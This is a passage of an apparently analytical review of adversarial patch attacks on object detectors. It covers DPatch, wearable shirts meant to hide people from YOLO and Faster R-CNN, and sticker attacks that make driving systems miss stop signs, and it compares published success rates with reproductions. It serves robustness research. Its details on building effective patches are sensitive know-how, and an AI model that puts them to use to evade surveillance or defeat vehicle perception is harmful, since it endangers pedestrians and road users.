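The largest error is in the untargeted attack on YOLO, where the paper prints an average of 0.00% although seven of the classes scored 9.10%. Lee and Kolter cite this result as 3.4%, which matches the average of the class scores. The printed average of 0.98% for the targeted attack on Faster R-CNN may come from an addition error, since counting only two of the three classes that scored 9.09% would give 0.99%. The text also gives Faster R-CNN's result under the untargeted patch as 0, while the table has 2.90%.

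The baseline is also uncertain. The table above uses the scores from the SafeAI 2019 workshop proceedings. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues report an mAP of 70.01% without a patch for the same detector with the same ResNet-101 backbone, and the class scores without a patch differ too. But the scores with a patch are identical in both versions. A different detector or test procedure should have changed those as well, so at least one version probably compares the patched scores with the wrong baseline.

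Many of the remaining scores are 9.09% or a simple fraction of it, such as 4.55% (a half), 2.27% (a quarter) and 1.82% (a fifth). The paper doesn't name its AP formula, but the 11-point version would produce this pattern. As in the example of the 50 buses, a class still scores 9.09% if the detector misses nearly every object in it but the top-ranked box is correct. If the highest precision at any point in the ranked list of boxes is one in four, the class scores 2.27%.

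This makes the error in the YOLO row less important than it looks. The seven classes at 9.10% account for 3.19 of the 3.40 mAP points, and YOLO may have found very few objects in any of them. On these figures, the patch left the detector close to useless in the digital test. The "below 1%" claim is still inaccurate for YOLO, since neither patch trained on it lowered mAP that far. For Faster R-CNN, the claim is correct for one patch, which targeted the class "cow" and left an mAP of 0.38%.

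The choice of target class mattered a lot. After 200,000 training iterations, the "cow" and "tv" patches had cut Faster R-CNN's score to near zero, but a "bike" patch left it at 24.72% and a "boat" patch at 33.50%. Liu and colleagues recommend that attackers choose "tv" or "cow". But they give only one result per class, so readers can't tell whether those classes are better targets or those training runs were lucky. A reimplementation that targeted "boat" and got 33% would match the paper's figure for that class but fall far short of its headline result.

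Patch size had little effect by comparison. "Cow" patches measuring 20, 40 and 80 pixels per side reduced mAP to 0.38%, 0.36% and 0.29%, respectively. The smallest would cover about 0.2% of a 416-pixel image, whereas patches in *Suppress with a Patch* had to cover about 2% to suppress more than half of the objects.

Position seemed to matter even less. Liu and colleagues compared a "bike" patch in a fixed position with one that moved at random during training. The printed averages are 25.14% and 25.51%, but the class scores for the fixed patch average 25.41%, so the printed figure may have two digits swapped. The two sets of class scores differ by 0.23 points on average and by at most 1.00, which is surprisingly close for two patches trained separately.

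### Transfer that beats the direct attack

The patch trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO to 0.02%, with scores of 0.00% in 13 of the 20 classes. Both patches trained on YOLO were less effective against it, reducing it to 1.85% and 3.40%. The patch trained on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN to 1.72%, between the results of the two patches trained on that detector. An attacker with a detector's gradients should normally do better than one who has never used that detector, so these results need an explanation.

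Liu and colleagues also trained an untargeted patch on COCO and tested it on detectors trained on Pascal VOC. The patch reduced Faster R-CNN to 28.00% and YOLO to 24.34%, a large drop but far from total. Both datasets consist of everyday photos, so it is hard to see why changing the dataset would weaken the attack so much when changing the architecture did not weaken it at all.

The paper has no control patch. A small patch in the corner covers few objects, but comparing it with an untrained square of random pixels would still have shown whether the transfer depended on the learned pattern or on some other property of the patch, such as extreme pixel values.

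### Pixels that no screen can show

Neither version of the DPatch paper describes the clipping step that Lee and Kolter found missing. Without it, training can push a pixel value far outside the valid range of 0 to 1, to 5 or −5 for example. The detector can still compute with such values, but no screen can display them. Saving the patch as an ordinary image file requires clipping or rescaling them, which changes the patch.

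Pixel values outside the range give the attacker a big advantage. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums of pixel values, so its response to an edge grows with the contrast. An edge between −5 and 5 has ten times the contrast of an edge between black and white, so the first convolution responds ten times as strongly. A tiny patch can therefore affect the network far more than any real object of the same size.

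Lee and Kolter tested DPatch and their own attack against YOLOv3 on COCO, first without clipping and then with it. The table gives mAP at three confidence thresholds.

| Threshold | No patch | DPatch, unclipped | Lee and Kolter, unclipped | DPatch, clipped | Lee and Kolter, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 9.21% | 0.25% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 7.23% | 0.1% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
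| 0.5 | 40.9% | 4.88% | 0.05% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

Without clipping, DPatch removed about five-sixths of YOLOv3's mAP at the lowest threshold. Lee and Kolter considered this consistent with the original 3.4%, but their 120-pixel-square patch had nine times the area of the original, which should have made the attack easier. With clipping, YOLOv3 kept more than 70% of its mAP.

The rise in mAP from 9.21% to 39.6% cannot be attributed to clipping alone, because the two tests also placed the patch differently. In the unclipped test, the patch stayed at one size in the top left corner. In the clipped test, it could appear anywhere in the photo, with random changes of angle, size and brightness, and it was often smaller. These changes all make an attack harder, and they also raised the mAP under Lee and Kolter's own attack from 0.25% to 13.8%, a smaller rise than DPatch's.

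The comparison between the two clipped attacks is also confounded. Lee and Kolter attribute the gap between 39.6% and 13.8% to DPatch's loss, which treats the patch as the only true object. But their version of DPatch also updates pixels by the raw gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient barely changes, whereas their own attack uses only the gradient's sign. This difference could account for part of the gap. They report that tuning the settings did not help DPatch much, which makes the update rule a less likely explanation but does not test it directly.

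Lee and Kolter also followed Liu and colleagues' description of the training rather than their equation for the untargeted attack. A team that instead followed the equation and clipped the pixels would be running an attack close to Lee and Kolter's own, and could expect a much better result.

Lee and Kolter make two claims that their tables do not fully support. They write that a clipped DPatch is only marginally better than a random image, but the tables contain no score for a random image. They also conclude that their patch takes YOLOv3 from 55.4% to single digits, which combines results from two different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.001, the clipped patch lowered the score from 55.4% to 13.8%. The drop was also large at a threshold of 0.5, where the score fell to single digits (7.2%) but started at 40.9%.

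### The same attacks on Pascal VOC

A fairer test of DPatch would keep the patch in the corner, use Pascal VOC and change as little as possible apart from clipping. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues came close to this in *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (2022). They attacked YOLOv2 with DPatch, Lee and Kolter's attack, and an attack by Saha and colleagues that minimises the probability of one chosen class.

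The team trained every patch for 100,000 iterations and clipped its values. During training, each patch was 100 pixels square and sat in the top left corner of a 416-pixel image. The team used only photos in which no object of interest touched the patch, so occlusion could not affect the result. The scores are average precision for the class "person". In one column, the team ignored any box that overlapped the patch. The last three rows come from a different set of photos, with the patch moved to the bottom right.

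| Test | Attack | AP | AP ignoring boxes on the patch | AP without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | DPatch | 71.42% | 75.01% | 76.13% |
| Training conditions | Lee and Kolter | 10.56% | 74.36% | 76.13% |
| Training conditions | Saha and colleagues | 59.36% | 59.47% | 76.13% |
| YOLOv2 with other weights | DPatch | 73.34% | 75.25% | 76.13% |
| YOLOv2 with other weights | Lee and Kolter | 60.35% | 75.42% | 76.13% |
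| YOLOv2 with other weights | Saha and colleagues | 75.55% | 75.55% | 76.13% |
| Patch moved to the opposite corner | DPatch | 70.61% | 77.87% | 80.01% |
| Patch moved to the opposite corner | Lee and Kolter | 53.02% | 78.73% | 80.01% |
| Patch moved to the opposite corner | Saha and colleagues | 74.28% | 75.87% | 80.01% |

Under training conditions, DPatch lowered YOLOv2's score by less than five points. Random placement and rotation can't explain this failure, because the patch never moved. Its size can't explain it either, because the patch had more than six times the area of the original. This result is the best evidence that DPatch, as both teams understood it, depends on invalid pixel values.

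This does not prove that clipping weakened the attack, because Labarbarie and colleagues did not also run DPatch without clipping. A bug or a poor setting in their version could have produced the same weak result. Liu and colleagues did not run the attack both ways with everything else kept the same either. The 2022 test also covered only one class, and training lasted half as long as it did for Liu and colleagues' targeted patches.

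Labarbarie and colleagues mention that clipping prevents infinite values as well as unrealistic colours, which suggests a possible explanation for DPatch's extraordinary transfer. If some pixel values become extremely large or infinite, the network's calculations can return meaningless numbers. That could happen in any detector, whatever the patch was trained on, and the mAP would fall to nearly zero. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the original experiments, but checking the range of pixel values in the original patches would quickly settle the question.

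### Hidden people or false boxes?

In the benchmark, Lee and Kolter's attack cut AP from 76.13% to 10.56%, but AP was 74.36% when the team ignored boxes on the patch. Nearly all of the drop came from false "person" boxes on the patch.

AP can collapse in this way even if the detector finds everyone. Suppose it finds the one person in each of 100 photos. If the patch adds eight false "person" boxes to every photo, all scoring higher than the correct ones, the ranked list of detections begins with 800 errors. Precision never rises above 100 in 900, so AP is 11%.

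Labarbarie and colleagues conclude that neither DPatch nor Lee and Kolter's patch has much effect on objects elsewhere in the scene. This is the effect that matters when a car must detect a pedestrian across the road from a poster carrying the patch. Only Saha and colleagues' attack had a sizeable effect, of nearly 17 points. It pushed the "person" probability towards zero in almost a quarter of the image.

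The conclusion may be too strong for Lee and Kolter's attack, because the benchmark used a confidence threshold of 0.0005. At that setting, a patch could lower every real person's score from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing AP much, as long as the evaluation ignores the false boxes. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would then miss everyone. Measuring recall at a threshold used in practice, with the boxes on the patch excluded, would show whether this happened.

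Lee and Kolter's results are also hard to explain by false boxes alone. Their clipped patch lowered AP across COCO's 80 classes, and at the lowest threshold no class had an AP above 34.69%. A patch that the detector mistook for a person would mainly lower AP for "person". To lower AP for every class, it would need to produce high-scoring false boxes in all of them. It seems more likely that the patch also suppressed some correct detections, at least on YOLOv3. The same reasoning applies to the original DPatch figures, where a patch labelled "tv" lowered AP for 19 other classes to 9.09% or less.

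The other rows of the benchmark weaken the claim that DPatch works in any position and on any detector, although they test only a clipped version trained in one corner. When boxes on the patch are ignored, DPatch lowered the score by about one point on a YOLOv2 with other weights and by about two in the opposite corner. A one-point difference means little here, especially because the benchmark lists the same unpatched score for both sets of weights, and two networks would rarely match to the second decimal. Saha and colleagues' patch lost most of its effect in both tests, so training had probably fitted it to one network and one position.

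### Which DPatch a library runs

Later teams often take an attack from a library. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source collection of attacks and defences, lists DPatch and RobustDPatch as separate attacks. If a paper says only that it "used DPatch" from a library, readers have to guess which of the two was used. Clipping can also depend on the user's settings. For one of the toolbox's classifier patches, the argument that sets the range of valid pixel values is optional and empty by default.

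Another problem is that a public PyTorch implementation of Liu and colleagues' attack requires PyTorch 0.4.0, released in 2018, and a YOLO model pretrained on Pascal VOC. The DPatch paper also leaves unclear which version of YOLO it attacks. It cites YOLOv2 but describes a default grid of 7 by 7 cells, which belongs to the original YOLO, and then uses 10 by 10. It gives no learning rate, and it reports about 200,000 training iterations although the axis of its training plot stops at 20,000. Anyone who reruns DPatch has to fill these gaps, and should report the smallest and largest pixel values in the finished patch along with the mAP.

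## Patches that hide people: reported rates and attempts to repeat them

A patch worn on clothing only has to hide the wearer, whereas a patch in the corner of a photo has to affect objects far away from it. Thys and colleagues tested their wearable patch on cardboard, and three later teams put adversarial patterns on clothing. In 2023, Dillon Niederhut reprinted all three clothing designs and got a success rate of 0% against YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. How much this result counts against the original papers depends on what each team measured.

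### Three garments as first reported

Xu and colleagues printed their pattern on the front of a white T-shirt and filmed it with an iPhone X. The test set had 24 videos with 928 frames in all, and each video showed two or three people walking, one in the adversarial shirt. The team shrank every frame to 416 by 416 pixels and set the confidence threshold at 0.7. At that threshold, both detectors found more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes.

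The shirt succeeded against YOLOv2 in an average of 57% of frames, with rates of 64% indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% in new places with new people. Its average against Faster R-CNN was 47%. In further tests with five new people and two phones, the shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and 20 degrees from straight on. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. The success rate was 63% for people running in place but only 32% for people sitting down, because sitting hides part of the print.

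The 57% figure may be slightly too high. Xu and colleagues chose the weight of the smoothness term partly by how well the printed shirts performed. A weight of 1 gave 82% in the digital test and 51% in print, while the weight they kept, 3, gave 74% and 57%. If they compared the weights on the same videos they used for the final score, some of the 57% comes from choosing the weight that did better on those videos.

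In the same experiment, Xu and colleagues reran an older attack by Thys and colleagues. They ran its code on their own footage and printed the resulting patch on the same kind of shirt, at the same size. The patch succeeded in only 18% of frames against YOLOv2. Xu and colleagues blamed the cloth, since the original patch had been on a rigid board, but the rerun had already reached only 24% in the digital test, so most of the weakness was there before printing. That weakness could come from wrinkles in the footage or from training on a few dozen videos. In the 2026 *AdvSerial* simulation, the patch that Thys and colleagues released did about as well as the one by Xu and colleagues, which suggests that the rerun was a poor copy of the original attack.

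Wu and colleagues tested eight printed garments on one wearer in ten places. In each place, they photographed each garment from the front and back at two distances. This made 40 photos per garment, and 360 in total with the control photos in ordinary clothes. They counted an attack as a success if the detector drew no box on the wearer, and as a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person. For YOLOv2, they used a raw score of zero as the cutoff, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.5.

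The sweatshirts with patterns trained on YOLOv2 succeeded about 50% of the time against that detector, but transferred poorly to others. With 40 photos per garment, chance could move a rate of 50% by about 15 percentage points either way. Larger prints succeeded more often than smaller ones, and repeating the pattern over the whole garment did not lower the success rate.

The two teams disagree about the thin-plate spline, the transformation that simulates wrinkles. It raised the success rate of Xu and colleagues' printed patches from 37% to 57%, but Wu and colleagues found that it made their shirts worse, and they suspect it made the optimisation harder. Xu and colleagues had measured real wrinkles on film, while Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling, so the disagreement may come from how each team used the spline.

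Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *InvisibiliTee*, covered the entire shirt with an adversarial pattern. They trained on about 65,000 fashion photos in which annotators had outlined each garment, so they could warp the pattern to fit the shirt and cut it along the edges. On images with the pattern pasted on, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 60.1% to 2.2% for YOLOv3 and from 56.4% to 0.7% for Faster R-CNN, each with a pattern trained on that detector. When they tested each detector on the pattern trained for the other, both scored 51.2%.

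These digital results lack a control, such as a plain grey shirt on the same people. RetinaNet, which the team had not used in training, scored 0.000 under both patterns at every IoU setting, and that result needs checking. The team also made a real shirt from printed fabric, and the paper shows a pedestrian wearing it and walking undetected from a car park into a building. But the paper gives no success rate for the printed shirt, so there is no physical figure to reproduce.

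| | Xu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | *InvisibiliTee* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment | T-shirt, printed on the front | Eight printed garments | T-shirt, printed all over |
| People in the main printed test | One wearer among two or three walkers | One wearer | One wearer shown |
| Images | 928 frames from 24 videos | 40 photos per garment | Not stated |
| Distance | Varied; worked well up to 4 m | Two distances | Not stated |
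| Confidence threshold | 0.7 | About 0.5 for YOLOv2 | Not stated |
| Printed success rate, YOLOv2 | 57% | About 50% | None |

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which also attacked YOLOv2 with printed clothes, reports higher success rates, up to 100% in static tests and 77% in dynamic ones.

### Is patch area what matters?

Niederhut (2023), in *Area is all you need*, argues that success rates had risen over the years mainly because the patches had become larger. To test this, he trained two patches on YOLOv2 with the same kinds of loss term as Thys and colleagues. One covered 30% of the person's bounding box during training and the other covered 20%. He printed each patch on two shirts, at 35 by 25 centimetres and 25 by 19 centimetres, and used a shirt with a black-and-white checkerboard as the control.

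One person wore each shirt in turn, 2 metres from a phone camera at chest height, and turned about 20 degrees to each side. A clip of around six seconds gave about 200 frames. A frame counted as a success if YOLOv2 reported no person with a confidence of at least 0.4. Niederhut also averaged the confidence over all frames, counting frames in which the detector found nobody as zero.

| Patch | Printed size | Success rate | Mean confidence |
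|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (control) | Not stated | 0% | 0.83 |
| Trained at 30% | Large | 43% | 0.33 |
| Trained at 30% | Small | 22% | 0.50 |
| Trained at 20% | Large | 0% | 0.70 |
| Trained at 20% | Small | 2% | 0.64 |

The small print has a little over half the area of the large one, and the first patch succeeded about half as often at that size, so size matters for a patch that works. But when both patches were printed large, with the same area, the first succeeded in 43% of frames and the second in none. Changing the pattern therefore made twice as much difference as changing the size, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. Niederhut trained only one patch of each kind, so the second may have failed simply because its training run went badly.

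A later simulation better supports the role of area. In *UV-Attack*, Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) rendered people in adversarial clothing and varied how much of the body the pattern covered. Against an R-CNN detector, the attack succeeded in 23% of cases when the pattern covered only the upper body, 47% when it also covered the arms, and 84% when it covered the thighs as well. Covering the limbs also makes the pattern visible from more angles, so area may not explain the whole increase. Small patches may also work well. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes wearers who go undetected behind printed squares of 24 centimetres, which have a third less area than Niederhut's large print.

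### A pattern made of tiles

Niederhut next tried to cover a whole shirt. His printer could not guarantee where a design would land on the fabric, so he needed a pattern that works wherever the tailor cuts it. He started with a small square, 5% of the size of the person's box, and repeated it across the training photo. He then used hand-drawn outlines to keep the pattern only on people's clothes. During backpropagation, the gradients from all the visible copies combined into one update of the original square. On the finished shirt, each square measured 8 centimetres.

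This pattern, filmed in the same way as the earlier shirts, succeeded in 89% of frames against YOLOv2, with a mean confidence of 0.05. It never succeeded against YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN. A second pattern, trained on YOLOv3, succeeded in 100% of frames against that detector and 53% against YOLOv2, but in none against Faster R-CNN.

Niederhut calls his 89% a new record and lists 63% for the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues as the best earlier result. He cites their paper under an earlier title, so the 63% probably comes from its first version. The July 2020 version gives 57%. Niederhut's result is higher than either figure, but the tests differ too much for the ranking to mean much. His lower confidence threshold made success harder, but his fixed distance of 2 metres made it easier than it was for people walking at various distances.

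### Three published patches on new shirts

For his last experiment, Niederhut took the patches from the three clothing papers. He opened each PDF, zoomed in until the figure filled the window and took a screenshot to print from. He had the T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues printed on the front of a white shirt, at 38 by 20 centimetres. He enlarged the pattern by Wu and colleagues to the full height of a long-sleeved shirt and mirrored it onto the sleeves. He centred the *InvisibiliTee* pattern on every panel of a T-shirt. He believed its makers had never printed the shirt, although their paper includes photos of the finished garment.

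All three shirts had a success rate of 0% against all three detectors. The mean confidence varied more:

| Shirt | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard (control) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| *InvisibiliTee* | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Most of the nine zeros agree with the original papers, so they are not failed replications. Wu and colleagues had reported that their YOLOv2 shirts transferred poorly. The pattern that Xu and colleagues illustrate was also made for YOLOv2, and in their digital tests such patterns reached only 10% to 13% on a detector they were not trained on. Niederhut chose an *InvisibiliTee* pattern trained on Faster R-CNN, and it had lowered YOLOv3's average precision only from 60.1% to 51.2% when pasted onto images.

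That leaves three tests of a pattern on the detector it was designed to fool. In two of them, the zero result contradicts a published rate for printed clothes: 57% for Xu and colleagues and about 50% for Wu and colleagues, both on YOLOv2. The third is *InvisibiliTee* on Faster R-CNN, for which the only published figures are digital. The reprint did lower that detector's confidence, from 0.98 to 0.79.

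### Why the reprints may have failed

Niederhut suspects that the images in the PDFs were too small. When he shrank video frames of his own tiled pattern before passing them to YOLOv2, the pattern's success rate fell from 89% to 79% at half the original width and to 7% at a quarter. He reasons that if low resolution lowers a patch's success rate by about 80 points, it would reduce published rates of 40% to 60% to zero.

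This evidence is weaker than it looks. Shrinking a frame blurs everything the camera recorded, while shrinking a figure affects only the pattern, which the printer then enlarges again. The 7% also depends heavily on the threshold. At a quarter of the width, 93% of frames scored at least 0.4, but the mean confidence was 0.49, so well over half of the frames must have scored below 0.7. At that threshold, which Xu and colleagues used, the shrunken pattern would have succeeded in most frames. Niederhut does not report how the control shirt scored in shrunken frames, so some of the drop in confidence may have nothing to do with the pattern.

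The large effect of shrinking the frames is also odd. YOLOv2 resizes every image to its own input size, commonly 416 or 608 pixels across. A frame at a quarter of its original width still has 480 pixels, so the detector lost at most about a fifth of the width it would have used. Niederhut says one cause may be that the program he used to shrink the frames blends pixels differently from other software. If so, the pattern may be more sensitive to the resizing method than to resolution.

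The original patches had low resolution to begin with. Wu and colleagues optimised a patch of 250 by 150 pixels, which a screenshot could capture in full if the PDF stored it at that size. *InvisibiliTee* tested low resolution directly and found that a pattern of 50 by 50 pixels still cut Faster R-CNN's average precision from 56.4% to 17.4%, while one of 200 by 200 cut it to 0.7%. But the team trained the smaller pattern at that resolution, and a patch shrunk after training may lose more of its effect.

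Compression is a less likely cause. When Niederhut saved his frames as JPEG files at 25% quality, his pattern still succeeded 74% of the time. However, his account of this test contains mistakes. He reports a loss of 9 points at the strongest compression in the text, but a loss of 15 in the table. The table also lists a mean confidence of 0.84 for the frames saved at 75% quality, although the neighbouring values suggest it should be closer to 0.08.

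Print size does not explain the result either. Niederhut's copy of the T-shirt pattern, which he thought was smaller than the original, measured 760 square centimetres. That is nearly as large as his own 875-square-centimetre patch, which succeeded in 43% of frames, and much larger than the 475-square-centimetre version, which succeeded in 22%. A mistake in orientation could do more damage, since one of Wu and colleagues' posters performed poorly when they held it upside down.

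Niederhut lists several other differences between his tests and the original ones, including the camera, the short distance and the outdoor setting. He does not list the confidence threshold, which affects the result for the T-shirt by Xu and colleagues. The reprint had a mean confidence of 0.75 on YOLOv2. Judging by the margin of error he gives, individual frames typically differed from that mean by about 0.07. If the scores followed a bell curve, between a tenth and a third of the frames fell below 0.7 and would have counted as successes in the original test, still well short of 57%. The threshold does not explain the failure of the shirt by Wu and colleagues, which scored 0.84 on YOLOv2, no lower than the checkerboard.

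Each zero also comes from a single clip of one person. Consecutive frames of the same person in the same light are nearly identical, so 200 of them contain far less information than 200 separate photos. The margins of error, mostly around 0.01, don't account for this or for differences between days, and Niederhut notes that the season had changed by the time he filmed the reprints. His results for the control shirt on YOLOv2 and for his own patterns are identical to those from his earlier experiments, so he probably did not film them again in the new light.

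His working patterns rule out some explanations. They achieved success rates of 89% and 100% with the same printer, wearer and procedure, so the method could detect a strong effect. But a printer that reproduces bold 8-centimetre tiles well may still lose the finer detail of another design.

The strongest evidence that the T-shirt pattern itself works comes from the *AdvSerial* simulation, in which the released patch defeated YOLOv2 far more often than grey clothing did. The simulation skipped the screenshot, the printer and the camera, so one of those stages, or the way Niederhut scored the result, probably explains why the patch was less effective in his test. His experiment is good evidence that someone who prints a patch from a PDF should not expect it to hide them from a detector, but much weaker evidence that the original teams' own shirts did not work.

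### Reruns by authors of rival attacks

The supplement to *DAP* describes an attempt to rerun NAP, a 2021 method that makes natural-looking patches with an image generator. The team used the generator BigGAN, set it to produce dogs as in the original work, and trained patches for YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on several datasets. In some cases the code never produced a realistic image. The supplement shows six such failures but gives no count of successful runs. These failures concern only realism, and an unrealistic patch could still hide a person from a detector.

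The team also printed patches made with both methods and photographed a person holding them, in a test with 100 samples. The table shows the share of samples in which the detector missed the person.

| Detector and condition | NAP | *DAP* |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny, flat paper | 30% | 75% |
| YOLOv3-tiny, crumpled paper | 20% | 65% |
| YOLOv7 | 18% | 52% |

The detectors found the person every time without a patch, but the tests included no grey or random sheet to show how much of the effect came from covering the body. The text also gives the recall for crumpled DAP patches as 45%, whereas a success rate of 65% implies 35%. The team struggled to get NAP to converge and may not have tested it at its best, so these figures are more useful as a lower bound on NAP's effectiveness than as a measure of DAP's lead.

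*UV-Attack* reruns several older methods on simulated people, including the T-shirt method by Xu and colleagues. Because a patch on the chest disappears when the wearer turns around, the team repeated the patch over the whole body. With the body in a fixed pose, the T-shirt method succeeded in 61% of cases against Fast R-CNN and 75% against YOLOv3. On 1,000 poses it had not been trained on, it succeeded in 11% and 10%. The paper's own method reached 86% and 88% on the same poses.

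The fixed-pose results show that a second team could get the T-shirt method to work, at least in simulation. The sharp drop in success on new poses is less informative, because *UV-Attack* trained the older method on one pose and its own on many. Xu and colleagues had trained the T-shirt method on videos of people walking. A fair comparison would have given both methods the same poses. The test still shows how much a success rate can depend on the wearer holding still.

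### Old shirts and new detectors

A published adversarial garment is designed against particular detectors and may not fool others. AdvT-Shirt-1K contains photos of people wearing shirts with adversarial patches that were optimised against older detectors. In 2026, *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* tested its eleven models on 41 of these photos. Nine models, including YOLO11s and RT-DETRv2, detected the wearer in every photo. InternVL3-2B missed the wearer in one photo and MiniCPM-V 4.6 in two. The paper concludes that the garments have no effect on these models, and it uses the photos as ordinary pictures of people.

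The conclusion is reasonable for these 41 photos, but the test can't show that the shirts have become less effective. That would also require running the original detectors on the same photos. If those detectors also found everyone, the shirts never worked in these scenes.

The method still works much better than the shirts do. On the same photos, new patches trained against each model had a conditional success rate of 100% on YOLO11s and YOLO26s, but only 2.5% on YOLO-World and MiniCPM-V 4.6. The test was purely digital, so it does not show whether a newly printed shirt would hide its wearer from YOLO11s.

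## Traffic-sign attacks rerun on benchmarks and in driving systems

A stop sign is flat, rigid and always the same shape, so a patch should distort less on it than on a T-shirt. But the camera is on a moving car, so the patch has to keep working at every distance from which the car could still brake.

### What the attack papers claimed

Eykholt and colleagues adapted RP2 (Robust Physical Perturbations) to attack detectors. The original algorithm had produced signs that fooled classifiers, but Lu and colleagues had found that those signs did not fool detectors. The new version minimised the highest "stop sign" probability in any box, placed and rotated the sign at random during training, and smoothed the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues printed the pattern either as a poster covering the whole sign or as two rectangular stickers. They filmed each sign starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and continued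 until it left the picture. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Each figure comes from several seconds of video, or 209 to 249 frames. The two rows also use different score thresholds. The team discarded YOLOv2 boxes scoring below 0.1, while their Faster R-CNN code defaulted to 0.8, and the higher threshold makes a miss much easier to achieve. They did not test blank stickers of the same size.

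Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, wanted an attack that worked from further away. They put earlier attacks' limits at about 12 metres and 15 degrees from straight on. Their hiding attack, which later papers call SIB, minimises

$$\alpha\,C + \beta\,p + c\,(loss_f)^{-1}$$

where $C$ is the confidence of the box around the sign, $p$ is its "stop sign" probability, and $loss_f$ is the squared difference between the network's internal features for the altered sign and for a clean one. The last term shrinks as the two sets of features move apart, so the attack disrupts the sign early in the network as well as in the final scores. Zhao and colleagues also trained on backgrounds where stop signs normally appear.

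The attacks had reported success rates of up to 92.4%, at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles up to 60 degrees to either side. Outdoors, the rates were over 60% against YOLOv3 and over 78% against Faster R-CNN. Against three detectors not used to train the attacks, the rates reached 90% indoors and 72% outdoors.

Jia and colleagues published a third attack, FTE, in 2022. They reported a success rate of 98.8%, and 89.8% when the attack was transferred to other models, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

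### Rebuilding the attacks without code

None of the teams behind RP2, FTE and SIB had released source code. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues asked the teams for their code without success, so they rebuilt RP2 and FTE from the papers. For SIB, they printed sign images that the SIB team had sent them.

The rebuilt RP2 stickers succeeded in 61.0% of frames outdoors, compared with 63.5% in the original test over the same 0 to 30 feet. This is one of the closest matches between an original patch result and an independent reimplementation. In 2024 the same laboratory rebuilt all three attacks and got 60.5% for RP2, 98.7% for FTE and 84.5% for SIB. The original figure for SIB was 60.5%, so the rebuilt version was clearly stronger.

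The RP2 results match only when the camera heads straight for the sign, as in the original filming. A real stop sign stands beside the road, so the 2023 team also filmed along the path a car would take. On that path, YOLOv2 missed the RP2 sign in 41.8% of frames at 4 to 5 metres and in only 10.0% at 5 to 10 metres. These distances are within or close to the original 30 feet, so the camera's path probably accounts for much of the drop.

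SIB did much worse on Faster R-CNN. The detector missed the sign in about 47% of frames at 40 to 45 metres and in none at shorter distances. A faulty reimplementation can't be the reason, because the image came from the original authors. Wang and colleagues suspect that the patch did not transfer because they used a different pretrained copy of Faster R-CNN. If so, a patch reported to work on "Faster R-CNN" may work on only one set of weights.

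The paper's overall success rates are averages of the share of missed frames across nine distance bands from 4 to 45 metres. The YOLO detectors can't find even a clean sign at the far end of that range, so misses there don't show that the attack worked. The last two columns of this table are recalculated from the paper's detection rates by distance.

| Attack and detector | Missed, attacked sign | Missed, clean sign (recalculated) | Difference |
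|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 points |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 points |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 points |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 points |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0.0% | 5.2 points |

RP2 has the highest success rate, 71.2%, but the smallest effect. That rate counts every miss beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the sign with stickers slightly more often than the clean one.

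### From a missed frame to a missed stop

A typical tracker registers a sign after a few detections in a row and forgets it only after a run of misses, so missing the sign in one frame doesn't make a car drive through a junction. To stop in time, the car must be tracking the sign when it reaches its braking distance. At a hard deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, that distance is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 at 30 mph and 20 at 35 mph.

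Wang and colleagues built this chain in a driving simulator. They combined a standard tracker with a route planner from Baidu's Apollo and speed control from OpenPilot, two driving systems in real use. Detections came from the simulator's record of the sign's position, and the team deleted them at random, at the rates they had measured on video of the printed signs. They made ten runs at each of the three speeds.

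The car stopped every time, with every attack. At 30 mph, for example, YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before the car had to brake. One of the tracker settings used elsewhere in the study drops a sign after six consecutive misses. If each frame has an independent 9.6% chance of a miss, the probability of missing the sign in six given frames is less than one in a million. That probability rises to about 5% at a miss rate of 60%, and about 74% at 95%.

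Deleting frames independently may favour the defender. On a real road, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because the light and angle that cause one miss are still there in the next frame. Replaying the recorded sequences of hits and misses would have been a fairer test of the tracker.

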